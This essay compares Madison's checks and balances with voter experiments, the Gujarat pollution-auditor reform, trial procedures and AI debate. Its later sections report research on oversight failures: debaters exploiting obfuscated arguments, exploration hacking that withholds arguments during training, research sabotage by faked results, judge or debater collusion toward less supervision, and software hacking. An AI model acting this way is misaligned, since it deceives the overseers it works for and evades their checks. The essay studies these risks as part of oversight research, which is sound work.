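Backing an undemocratic measure cut a candidate's share of the vote from 50% to 38%, which would be a landslide defeat in a real election. That average overstates how readily voters punish their own party's candidate, because it includes people who had little reason to like the candidate anyway. In contests between a Democrat and a Republican, 63.1% of voters chose their own party's candidate when neither candidate had backed such a measure. (The figure is low because chance often gave that candidate policies they disliked.) When their own party's candidate had backed one, 54.8% still chose that candidate. The drop of 8.3 points means that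 about 13% of a candidate's supporters in the party deserted.

Voters were much stricter with the other party. When one of its candidates committed an offence, about a third of the people who would otherwise have crossed over to that candidate did not. Graham and Svolik estimate that voters apply only about half the usual penalty to their own side, and that Democrats and Republicans do so about equally. Independents who leaned towards a party deserted in large enough numbers to defeat its offending candidate. People who identified with the party split about evenly, and most strong partisans stayed.

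The type of offence mattered less than one might expect. Candidates lost 16 points for wanting to prosecute journalists and 14 for ignoring court rulings, but only 10.5 for supporting a governor who rules by executive order. Bypassing the legislature, the encroachment that most worried Madison's defenders in Congress, was among the offences voters minded least. Voters punished candidates more for extramarital affairs or convictions for underpaying taxes than for any of the undemocratic measures.

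### Why polarization protects offenders

Graham and Svolik explain the pattern with a model in which voters dislike candidates whose policies are far from their own, and add a fixed penalty for an undemocratic position. Suppose policies run from 0 to 100, the dislike is the distance squared, and the penalty is 400. One candidate stands at 40 and the other at 60. If the candidate at 60 backs an undemocratic measure, a voter at 60 counts 400 against him for the measure and 400 (20 squared) against his rival for distance, and so is indifferent between them. Voters between 50 and 60, who would otherwise have supported him, switch to the rival.

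If the candidates are instead at 30 and 70, the voter torn between them is at 55, because 15² + 400 = 25² = 625. Only voters between 50 and 55 now desert their candidate, although nobody cares less about democracy than before. If voters also move away from the middle, fewer are left in that range.

Voters' choices fit this prediction. When the two candidates' policies were the same, or their differences cancelled out, about 16% of voters abandoned a candidate who committed an offence, and the share fell substantially as the policies moved apart. An offence reduced a candidate's support by 12.9 points among voters who saw little difference between the candidates and by 3 points among those with the strongest preferences, though the second estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

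Real candidates are further apart than most of the invented ones, so Graham and Svolik looked separately at contests that resembled real elections, in which a Democrat faced a Republican who stood to the right on both issues. The penalty in these contests was 3.5% of the vote. That changes the margin by about 7 points, because each voter who switches takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. Only about 5% of House districts had a margin that small in 2016, and about 15% did in 2018. In all the others, a candidate from the stronger party could have backed one of these measures and still won.

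Primaries let voters punish an offender without electing the other party, and offenders did lose somewhat more in contests within one party (13.3%) than in contests between parties (10.4%). But Democrats were the most eager to punish a Republican, and vice versa, and most states don't let members of one party vote in the other's primary.

### A test with a real candidate

In May 2017, the day before a special election for Montana's only House seat, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter who was asking him about health care. The state's three main newspapers withdrew their endorsements the next morning. By then most absentee voters had sent in their ballots, so they voted without knowing about the assault.

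Graham and Svolik used figures from 87 precincts in five counties to compare how the Republican vote had changed since November 2016 among absentee voters and among people who voted on election day. Gianforte lost about 3.6 points among election-day voters, close to the penalty in the realistic contests, but still won the seat by 6 points. The losses came in politically mixed precincts, with little sign of any in strongly Republican ones.

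The comparison uses real votes, but hitting a reporter is an odd stand-in for removing a check. Some people who disliked the attack may simply have thought Gianforte had a bad temper. The analysis also covers precincts rather than individuals, and almost none of the precincts were strongly Democratic, so it can't test whether Democrats would have been as forgiving.

### Other experiments and other readings

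John Carey and colleagues (2018), whose candidate experiment Graham and Svolik describe as the closest to their own, also found that Americans punish violations of democratic principles but that partisanship can outweigh the punishment. The agreement makes the basic result more credible, though both experiments share the weaknesses of using invented candidates. Neither includes a campaign. In a real one, an opponent would advertise the offence, which should increase the penalty, while party leaders and friendly media would argue that it was justified.

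Making people choose a candidate also hides abstention, which is one way voters can punish candidates. Graham and Svolik found that the more strongly people preferred an undemocratic candidate, the more likely they were to say they would abstain. A supporter who stays home reduces the candidate's margin by half as much as one who switches to the opponent.

Suthan Krishnarajan (2023), in *Rationalizing Democracy*, disputes that voters knowingly trade democracy for policy. In survey experiments in the United States and 22 other democracies, he found that people tend to see undemocratic behaviour as democratic when it serves policies they want. The earlier ratings in Graham and Svolik's survey don't settle this, because people may condemn a practice in general but excuse it when their own side uses it. If Krishnarajan is right, telling voters that democracy matters will do little, because they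 already think they are defending it.

In other experiments, researchers asked people about presidents directly, and the results seem to conflict. *The Public Cost of Unilateral Action* (Andrew Reeves and Jon Rogowski, 2018) found that Americans thought less of a president who achieved a policy alone than of one who achieved it through Congress. The difference was greatest among people who supported the president's policy. *Constitutional Qualms or Politics as Usual?* (Dino Christenson and Douglas Kriner, 2017) found instead that people judged unilateral action mainly by party and policy, and had little instinctive concern for checks and balances.

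The two findings are easier to reconcile given what the voter has to give up in each case. A voter who wants a policy loses nothing by preferring that Congress pass it. But presidents usually act alone because Congress won't pass the policy, and then a voter who respects the check has to go without the policy. Voters may sincerely prefer the constitutional process and still forgive a president of their own party who bypasses it.

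These results probably overstate how much voters would punish a legislator for letting a president encroach. The invented candidates had openly backed an undemocratic measure, while such a legislator has usually just kept quiet, which voters are less likely to notice. The legislator also has to win a primary among the people least inclined to punish the president. Kriner and Schickler's survey experiment on investigations gives one reason for more optimism, since Democrats did react when a committee led by their own party accused Obama. Voters may be more willing to accept a check when somebody they trust has already made the accusation.

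### Auditors who worked for the polluters

Outside politics, it is easier to test whether a checker should depend on the person being checked. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, who visits three times and measures what comes out of the chimneys and drains. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. The state's High Court set up the scheme in 1996 with several safeguards on paper. An auditing firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose its licence for false reports.

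Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that the safeguards had not worked. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit of 150 milligrams of airborne particles per cubic metre, but independent engineers who measured the same chimneys found that 59% exceeded it.

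Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement for two years at about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants, and a central fund paid the auditor 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically within two weeks. In the second year the fee also depended on accuracy, with the most accurate half of the auditors getting 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter getting 35,000.

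Under the old arrangement, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings across all pollutants as within the limit. The new arrangement cut false reports by about 80%. The change is visible in the readings for airborne particles. Auditors who invent a reading tend to choose one safely but not suspiciously below the limit, so a large cluster there is a sign of invention.

| Share of particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Old arrangement | New arrangement |
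|---|---|---|
| Auditors' reports | 73% | 39% |
| Independent re-checks | 19% | 14% |

Auditors under the new arrangement still reported too many convenient numbers, but far fewer than auditors under the old one. Fifteen firms worked under both arrangements in the second year, and the same firm reported more violations at the plants where the central fund was paying, so the improvement did not come simply from better auditors moving to the better-paid work. This is stronger evidence for Madison's first condition than any comparison of countries or states could provide, because the people, the training and the law were the same and only the incentives differed.

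### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues had engineers measure emissions at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new arrangement. That is a bigger change than it sounds, because the standard deviation measures how widely readings vary, and these varied a lot. For one common measure of water pollution, at plants that discharged without further treatment, a standard deviation was nearly seven times the legal limit. A few extremely dirty plants accounted for part of the difference, and the estimate shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the highest readings.

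The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, however. The reductions came almost entirely from the worst polluters and were mostly in water pollution. This is probably because the regulator rarely imposed severe penalties on plants that were only slightly over the limit. When its own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, it issued a closure warning or ordered the plant's power cut off more than 70% of the time. Plants less than 50% over the limit faced these penalties in under 10% of cases.

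An audit is a check that works by exposing misconduct. In Gujarat, a regulator with the power to punish was ready to act on what the audits exposed, whereas nobody with that power was ready to act on the findings of Pennsylvania's Council of Censors. If the Gujarat regulator had sided with the factory owners, more accurate audits might have improved the records and changed nothing else.

### Which part of the reform worked

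Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so their experiment can't show how much each part contributed. The central fund most directly ended the auditors' dependence on the plants, but without re-checks, an auditor on a fixed fee could have kept the money and invented the readings, or taken a bribe as well. Re-checks might have achieved little if plants could still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would have kept bringing in work. Assigning auditors at random would have been pointless if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking readings.

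Testing the parts separately would have required many more plants. Three components, each present or absent, make eight combinations, so 473 plants would leave about 59 for each. Some combinations would also have been so obviously easy to cheat that they were hardly worth testing.

Reported pollution at the plants in the new arrangement rose at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay. The rise was about a quarter of a standard deviation compared with the other plants, after allowing for trends. But the bonus's start date was not random, so something else that began that year could have caused the rise. Auditors who had recently been re-checked at an old-style plant also became more accurate at such plants, which suggests that fear of discovery mattered by itself. Higher income alone is unlikely to explain the greater honesty under the new arrangement, because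 an audit firm that worked under both arrangements had the extra money in both cases and was still less honest where the plant paid it.

The experiment lasted two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers doing the re-checks might eventually collude with the auditors. The same problem arises for any supervisor of supervisors. It may be less severe when the second inspector is hard to identify in advance, as with an unannounced visitor.

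The nearest equivalents in government are inspectors general, public auditors and special prosecutors. Presidents often choose them and can sometimes dismiss them, as Trump did in 2025, so they are in much the same position as Gujarat's auditors before the reform. Long terms protect them from dismissal but don't change who chooses them. Hungary's audit chief had a 12-year term but came from Fidesz, and filling the post by lot from a wide pool would have addressed that better than a longer term. American appeals courts assign judges to panels in much this way, though presidents choose the pool.

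Legislators are harder to reform this way than paid inspectors. A country can't assign them to presidents by lot, and their voters and parties will always have some influence over them. A second inspector also can't check their judgments by repeating a measurement, as engineers can by putting a probe in the same chimney ten days later. Honest experts may disagree for years about whether a president has exceeded his powers, so a country would have no reliable basis for awarding a bonus for accuracy. The experiment is much stronger evidence for using independent inspectors on matters of fact, such as where money went or who received an order, than for a general claim about branches of government.

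### Two advocates or one investigator

Gujarat's reformers tried to make the inspector neutral. Dewatripont and Tirole's model of advocates supports a different approach, which is to pay two partisans to search for opposite evidence. Courts use both approaches. In the adversarial procedure of the United States and England, each side finds and presents its own evidence to a judge or jury that mostly listens. In the inquisitorial procedure common in continental Europe, the judge does much of the investigating.

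The economist Gordon Tullock thought adversarial trials were obviously worse than inquisitorial ones. Zywicki sets out Tullock's reasoning in *Gordon Tullock's Critique of the Common Law*. Suppose each side supplies 45% of the resources in a trial and the court supplies 10%. One of the parties is in the wrong, so only 55% of the effort goes towards finding the right answer, and the rest goes towards hiding it. If the court supplied 90% and each party 5%, 95% of the effort would go towards finding the right answer. Tullock admitted he had no real data to support his belief that inquisitorial courts make fewer mistakes. He also assumed that the investigating judge works hard and starts with an open mind.

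Laboratory experiments have tested those assumptions, usually with volunteers playing the parts. In 1972 John Thibaut, Laurens Walker and Allan Lind found that an initial bias affected people's verdicts less when two opposed presenters gave them the facts than when one person presented everything. The next year they found that adversarial lawyers with a weak case worked harder than neutral investigators. As Zywicki reports, the adversarial side was also better at finding hard-to-find facts. When the facts were easier to find, it produced no more information overall.

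This is roughly what the advocacy model predicts, but the extra work isn't always useful. Zywicki points out that a case may be weak because the party is in the wrong, and more evidence for the wrong side may merely take up everyone's time. It could also make a lopsided case look balanced.

Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker and two colleagues (2000) found that whether an adversarial or an inquisitorial procedure works better depends on what the opponents know. In their experiment, one party deserved to lose and knew a damaging fact that nobody else knew. Under adversarial rules, the two parties controlled the evidence and a referee decided at the end. Under inquisitorial rules, the referee controlled the questioning. The inquisitorial referee uncovered the truth more often and made more accurate decisions when the party that deserved to win did not know what the opponent was hiding. When that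 party had a clue about the hidden fact, the adversarial procedure did better.

A rival with a clue knows which question to ask, but without one has no obvious advantage over a neutral questioner. The same may be true of a legislature. An opposition party that receives a leaked document can pursue it more energetically than a neutral official would. If the president's staff keep quiet, the opposition may not know there is anything to pursue, and an auditor with a standing right to read the files is more likely to find it.

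In *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making* (Block and Parker, 2000), inquisitorial referees were more often right than adversarial ones when the damaging fact stayed hidden. Adversarial referees had a stronger tendency to split the disputed money equally, which may feel fair to someone who has heard two confident stories but gives half the money to a party who deserved none. Experimental subjects still invariably preferred the adversarial procedure, whichever system they were used to at home, according to *Adversarial or Inquisitorial* (Crombag, 2003). This preference may help people accept a decision, but it isn't evidence that the decision is correct.

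The laboratory referees had no stake in who won, which is the biggest difference from a legislature. When the House investigates a president, the majority that hears the evidence also chooses most of the witnesses and will run for reelection alongside one side of the dispute. An impeachment trial is closer to the experiments because two sets of advocates address a separate chamber, but the senators who decide belong to the same two parties as the advocates. We can therefore learn more from the experiments about how to uncover a president's secrets than about whether a Senate will act on them.

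## AI debate: its rules, its proofs and how it differs from Madison's design

Developers train AI systems partly by asking people to rate the systems' work and rewarding what the raters approve. This works only if the raters can tell good work from bad. A lawyer can check a one-page contract written by an AI model, but can't read hundreds of pages every time the model needs feedback, and might miss a subtle flaw even then. If raters approve flawed contracts because they look sound, the model learns to write contracts that look sound, whether or not they are.

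Gujarat's engineers could check an auditor's measurement by repeating it, but there may be nobody who can check some AI work that way. In AI debate, a rival AI system looks for the flaws.

### The rules

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed AI debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while working at OpenAI. Two systems see the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one system gains exactly what the other loses. Training strengthens whatever helped each system win. After training, developers can use the systems' answers without running the debates.

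Papers on debate often call the two systems Alice and Bob. In an example from Irving and colleagues, they debate where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge may not have thought of the passport or heard of the express service, but can follow the exchange. The debaters pursue one line of argument instead of listing every advantage of each place, and a debater who switches to Hawaii halfway through loses.

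The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, honest answers should win more often, and training should make both systems more honest. Irving and colleagues said that only experiments could show whether the claim holds in a particular setting.

The two systems shouldn't share a reward. A developer might want to reward both when both are honest, but has no independent way to recognise honesty, so the systems could collect the reward by telling lies that agree with each other. Tirole's inspector and contractor could collude in the same way. A zero-sum reward removes the gain from colluding, at least within a single debate. The debaters also need to be about equally strong, because a much stronger one could tell lies that its opponent couldn't refute. The easiest way to ensure this is to have a system debate a copy of itself.

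### Halving a disputed sum

Suppose the question is what a list of 1,024 numbers adds up to. The judge can look up any number on the list and add two numbers, but does not have time for all 1,023 additions. The true total is 51,200, and Alice claims it is 51,300.

Bob objects. Alice must now state the totals of the first 512 numbers and the last 512, and the judge checks that they add up to 51,300. Since the claimed total is wrong, at least one of the two smaller totals must be wrong. Bob can add up the list, so he says which one, and Alice then splits that half in two. Each round halves the disputed part of the list. After ten rounds Alice has to defend a claim about one number, for example that the 37th is 150. The judge looks at the list, sees 50 and declares Bob the winner.

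The judge has done ten additions and looked up one number. If Alice had stated the true total and split it correctly, Bob would have ended up objecting to a number the judge could see was right, whichever half he disputed in each round. So Alice's best strategy is to tell the truth from the start. Irving and colleagues describe a similar debate about how many prime numbers there are below a very large number.

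Another format saves the judge even more work. Alice writes out all 1,023 additions, Bob points to one that is wrong, and the judge checks only that one. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated how little of such a debate a judge has to read. Here, Bob has 1,024 possible messages, one for each addition and one for "no error". Ten bits (ones or zeros) are enough to tell them apart, so the judge reads ten bits and the three numbers in the disputed addition. Doubling the length of the list adds one bit, so a list of a million numbers needs only 20 bits for Bob's message.

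### What the original proof assumes

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources needed to solve them, to show how far debate could expand the range of problems a judge can handle. They modelled the human judge as a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If this program checks a single system's answer, it can handle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to check once found. If it judges a debate, it can handle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out who wins a game of Go that has a limit on the number of moves.

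The proof treats a debate as a game in which the players take turns. Alice's answer is right if she can make an opening statement and then respond to whatever Bob says until the judge agrees. Mathematicians already knew that every problem in PSPACE can be put in this form.

The result assumes optimal play, in which both debaters always make the best possible move, even if finding it would take more computing power than any real system has. Irving and colleagues call the complexity results "analogies only" and don't expect practical training to reach all of PSPACE. Bob's task was easy in the sum example because anyone with a computer can find out which half is wrong, but for other questions finding the error can be the hardest part.

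### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reported in 2020 on debates with human judges and human debaters. They found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They called these obfuscated arguments and had no solution to the problem.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) use prime numbers to illustrate the problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Their example is a number several hundred digits long that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. Alice claims that the number is prime, divides the range of possible factors in two and says that neither half contains one. Bob knows that this is false but doesn't know which half to challenge. If he guesses each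 time, the chance that his chosen range still contains a factor after ten halvings is about one in a thousand, and a range this large takes hundreds of halvings.

In this case the judge could run the quick test too. The problem is more serious when no such test exists, because the judge must then decide how to rule if Bob finds no flaw. Ruling for Alice would reward lying, but ruling against her would make honest debaters lose whenever they need a long argument, since a sound argument and a cleverly flawed one can look the same.

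Lying can therefore be easier than refuting a lie, at least for some questions. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) does report experimental support for the original claim that lying is harder, but describes its results as preliminary.

### Writing the whole argument out

One solution is to make Alice write down every step. Bob points to one step, and the judge checks it. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras prove that an honest debater can win this kind of debate with little more computing than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. If the debate were about a contract, people would have to judge only a fixed number of sentences, however long the contract was.

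People don't always agree, so the method also has a version for uncertain judgements. Suppose the systems are reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and Alice leaves out a study as badly flawed. Alice must then predict what share of people would call it flawed, say three-quarters. If Bob disputes the prediction, the judge asks a number of people, and Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to three-quarters. If the final answer is ten times as sensitive to small errors in such judgements, the judge must ask about 100 times as many people, because the number needed rises with the square of the sensitivity.

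The proof assumes that people could check the whole argument given enough time, and that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out the further difficulty that a version detailed enough for people to check can be far too long for an AI system to write, even when the system's own reasoning is short. The debaters would then have to split the argument into parts again, which brings back the hidden flaw.

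### Asking for probabilities instead of flaws

In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a solution called prover-estimator debate, in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into a few smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks one of these claims and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low. They repeat this with the claim she picked until they reach one that a person can judge.

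Suppose Alice again claims that the large number is prime, divides the possible factors into four ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob replies that exactly one does and that each is equally likely, which gives each of Alice's four statements a 75% chance of being true. In a simplified version of the scoring, Alice can call one of these estimates too high, gaining 75 points if the statement is false and losing 25 if it is true. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so the challenge succeeds one time in four and gains nothing on average (0.25 × 75 − 0.75 × 25 = 0). Alice also receives points at the start that depend on how far Bob agrees with the opening claim, but Bob has run the quick test and doesn't agree at all.

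Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can hold down a dishonest prover's average winnings in this way without using vastly more computing power. But the estimator's work grows exponentially with the number of parts in each split, so Alice can divide a claim into only a few parts at a time.

Bob can use the same tactic against a true claim. If Alice splits a sound argument into four steps that must all hold, Bob can say that exactly one of them is wrong. His estimate for each step is then off by only 25 points, but his verdict on the whole argument is completely wrong. The proof therefore guarantees a win for an honest prover only if the argument is "stable", meaning that small errors about the parts can't add up to a large error about the whole. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, for example, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be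 wrong before the majority disappeared. A long mathematical proof is unstable because one wrong step can ruin it. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are sound. An honest prover must also be able to answer every smaller claim in the argument.

The main theorem in the first version of the paper contained an error in how it defined stability. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found and corrected it, and the current version dates from July 2026. Beth Barnes, who had helped to identify the problem of obfuscated arguments, commented on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), the post that announced the method. She was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split claims into parts.

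### When one system is enough

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) doubt that developers can count on having two equally able systems, one of which tells the truth. They show that for some tasks a judge can check a single system without an opponent.

Suppose an answer depends on an AI system's predictions of 1,000 human judgements, and would change only if at least 50 predictions were wrong. If 50 are wrong, a judge who checks 60 at random will find at least one error about 95% of the time. Gujarat's random re-checks relied on the same principle. But if a single wrong prediction can change the answer, a random sample of 60 will include it only 6% of the time, whereas a rival who has found the error can point the judge straight to it.

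Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no single-system method can work efficiently for every task of this kind. A rival is therefore most valuable when one hidden mistake in an argument would change the answer. But prover-estimator debate tends to reject such arguments, so the judge would need doubly-efficient debate, which requires Alice to be able to write out the whole argument.

### What a developer would still have to show

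A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, outlines one that relies on debate. In its hypothetical example, an AI agent does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection and sends out a research paper, and then the company resets the data centre.

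The argument has four steps:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays well gives correct answers nearly all the time.
3. Training continues while the company uses the agent, so its error rate stays low.
4. A small number of errors can't do serious harm.

To illustrate the last step, suppose debate limits the agent to one bad action in 1,000 and the agent takes 5,000 actions before each reset. It will then take about five bad actions. If sabotage requires 50, the company is fairly safe even if the agent chooses its errors to do as much damage as possible. If one bad action is enough, the argument fails. Buhl and colleagues accept that this will probably be true of the most dangerous systems.

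Buhl and colleagues say the first step has a major gap. A system might avoid trying certain winning arguments during training so that training never reinforces them, which researchers call exploration hacking. Nobody yet has a reliable way to rule this out. One possible test is to keep training Bob while leaving Alice unchanged. If Alice's winnings hardly fall, Bob probably hadn't been holding back the arguments that would beat Alice. The test provides only one piece of evidence, and Buhl and colleagues propose it mainly as a check on Alice.

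The second step depends on human judges. Their random mistakes should cancel out over many debates, but debaters can learn to exploit a bias that most judges share. In practice, a model would usually stand in for the judges, and Buhl and colleagues worry that it might misrepresent what people think, perhaps in collusion with the debaters. Some knowledge, such as an experienced researcher's sense of which project is worth trying, is also hard to defend in an argument. The step also needs a solution to obfuscated arguments, and prover-estimator debate offers one only for stable arguments.

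Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument is "not strong with current techniques". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises safety cases for AI alignment more broadly, arguing that they are mostly attempts to justify a system that developers have already built, whereas safety-critical industries use safety cases to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life.

### Debaters and officials compared

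Some writers on AI have made the comparison with constitutional government themselves. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Eric Drexler argues that "checks and balances" among AI systems can produce trustworthy answers even if nobody trusts any single system. He recalls that Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI, urged him to publish the idea around 1990. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) cites *Federalist 51* and proposes a "Madisonian" design that would balance power among AI systems, people, companies and states rather than have two systems argue. Irving and colleagues instead compared debate to courts, where experts explain a subject to judges and juries who don't know it.

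Madison had to rely on the ambitions officials already had, and party loyalty often directs those ambitions away from checking. A developer can assign opposed interests directly. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), for example, instructs each debater to defend an assigned statement, treat winning as the primary objective and never concede. The 2018 proposal is less strict because it allows both systems to give the same answer.

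But a reward affects a system only through training, and the training may not work as intended. A system might hold back its best arguments, as a committee chair might decline to investigate the president. Two systems might also share a goal outside the debate, such as less supervision, just as two officials may want the same party to win.

Drexler lists conditions that make collusion easier, including few participants, similar histories and aims, free communication and repeated dealings. A system that debates a copy of itself thousands of times could meet most of them. He recommends many different systems with limited contact, so that any one of them can expose the others. But the easiest way to make debaters equally strong is to use copies, which conflicts with this advice. Copies are also likely to share errors.

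A single judge decides an AI debate. Under Madison's design, voters, courts and the other branches each decide part of what happens to an official who exceeds their powers, so no single biased judge determines the outcome. But a debate's judge, unlike a senator in an impeachment trial, needn't have any stake in which side wins.

Debate also works best when the debaters can narrow a dispute to something the judge can check, such as a single addition. Disputes between branches of government often don't narrow this way. Pennsylvania's censors already agreed on most of the facts, so more rounds of argument would probably have led them back to their disagreement about how much power a legislature should have.

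The political analogy is weakest on the power to block. A debater can expose a flaw but cannot veto anything, so it has no other way to resist if the judge isn't convinced. Doubly-efficient debate comes closest to a veto, because once training is over, the developer trusts Alice's output unless Bob points out a flaw. But Bob's objection stops the output only because the developer has decided to act on it.

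*AgentCity* (2026) describes a design for groups of AI agents that is more like Madison's. Each of the design's three branches constrains the other two. Agents make the working rules, software carries them out and people settle disputes. If people are slow to respond to a warning, an automatic freeze can halt suspect work. People also decide when a freeze applies and how to evaluate the agents, while the agents control matters such as budgets and deadlines.

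In AI debate, the developer sets all the rules, and the debaters have no legitimate way to change them. Fidesz, by contrast, could rewrite the procedure for choosing the judges who ruled on its actions. Irving and colleagues warn, however, that a very capable system might hack the software so that both debaters win every time.

The fixed rules also mean that debate places no limit on the developer, who chooses the questions, the judge and the reward. Madison wanted to restrain the people who hold power, which here means the developer. A developer that doesn't want to hear about a flaw can ignore the verdict or stop holding debates, and neither debater can prevent it.

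## Experiments on AI debate and on errors that models share

The proofs about AI debate assume that debaters always make the best possible move. Real models don't, so only experiments can show whether a debate helps a judge who is weaker than the debaters. Most experiments compare how well the judge does after reading a debate, after questioning a single adviser who argues for one answer, and without help.

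### Judges who had not read the story

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) made the judge weaker by hiding information. Each question was about a science-fiction story several thousand words long, which only the debaters had read. The judge saw the question and two possible answers, the right one and the most tempting wrong one, followed by three rounds of argument between two copies of the same model. Debaters could quote from the story, and software marked the quotations that matched the text, so the judge knew which were genuine.

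| Share of questions answered correctly | No help | Single adviser | Debate | Reading the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% or more (estimate) |
| AI judges | 48% | 54% | 76% | 93% |

Each question had two possible answers, and AI judges without help did no better than guessing. Debate closed about 60% of the gap between their accuracy and that of judges who could read the story. For human judges, it closed nearly all of the equivalent gap. The adviser had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed the adviser would have scored 50%.

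Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive by having each write several versions of an argument and a separate model pick the most convincing. Judges became more accurate when both debaters improved, but less accurate when a single adviser did. In the debates, extra skill helped the side with the right answer more than the side with the wrong one. This supports the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least where the judge can trust quotations. A debater with the wrong answer had to explain away passages that the judge knew were real.

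### Judges who saw everything

Hiding a text from the judge is an artificial handicap, since someone supervising a very capable AI system might have every document and still be unable to follow the reasoning. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, therefore tested AI judges on nine tasks. In three, the debaters had read an article that the judge couldn't see. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, the judge had the same material as the debaters but was usually a weaker model.

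When the article was hidden, every judge except the weakest did better with a debate than with a single adviser or no help. The weakest judge did no better with a debate than alone. Judges did best when they were given the article.

The results were much less favourable when nothing was hidden from the judge. Debate still beat the single adviser, but on the text questions only one of the four judges, GPT-3.5, did clearly better with a debate than without help. Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse with a debate, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself. On the questions with images, the difference between debate and no help was not statistically significant. Much of the benefit that Khan and colleagues found may therefore have come from debaters passing on information that the judge lacked.

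An adviser who must argue for the wrong answer half the time is also easy to beat. Kenton and colleagues separately analysed the cases in which the adviser argued for the answer it would have chosen, which was right on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. Judges were about as likely to believe the adviser when it was wrong as when it was right. In the equivalent debates, judges caught many more of the wrong choices but also rejected more of the right ones, so their overall accuracy was no higher and often lower. Debate could still be better for training, because a model rewarded for its mistakes will learn to repeat them.

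### What newer models change

More recent experiments give a better idea of when debate works. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed solution.

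For three of the five pairs of models, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points over hearing only from the proposer. These pairs included Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash as judge and Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 as judge. The score gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions. For the other two pairs, the critic made no clear difference.

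Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked the solution much less often after receiving criticism, which it treated as testimony to summarise. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the three successful pairs were also the most capable.

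Elasky and colleagues' critic was free to agree with the proposer, so the setup was closer to a second opinion than a contest. A single critique provided nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds added nothing. Kenton and colleagues also found in 2024 that three rounds were no better than one. In theory, debate uses many rounds to narrow a dispute to a point that the judge can check, but neither experiment shows much sign that models do this without training.

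People may gain more from debates than AI judges do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports experiments with 507 human judges on ten little-known developments in science and technology. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the topic. For example, someone who thinks that supersonic aircraft never existed will probably misjudge a statement about American policy towards them in the 1970s. Each judge then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

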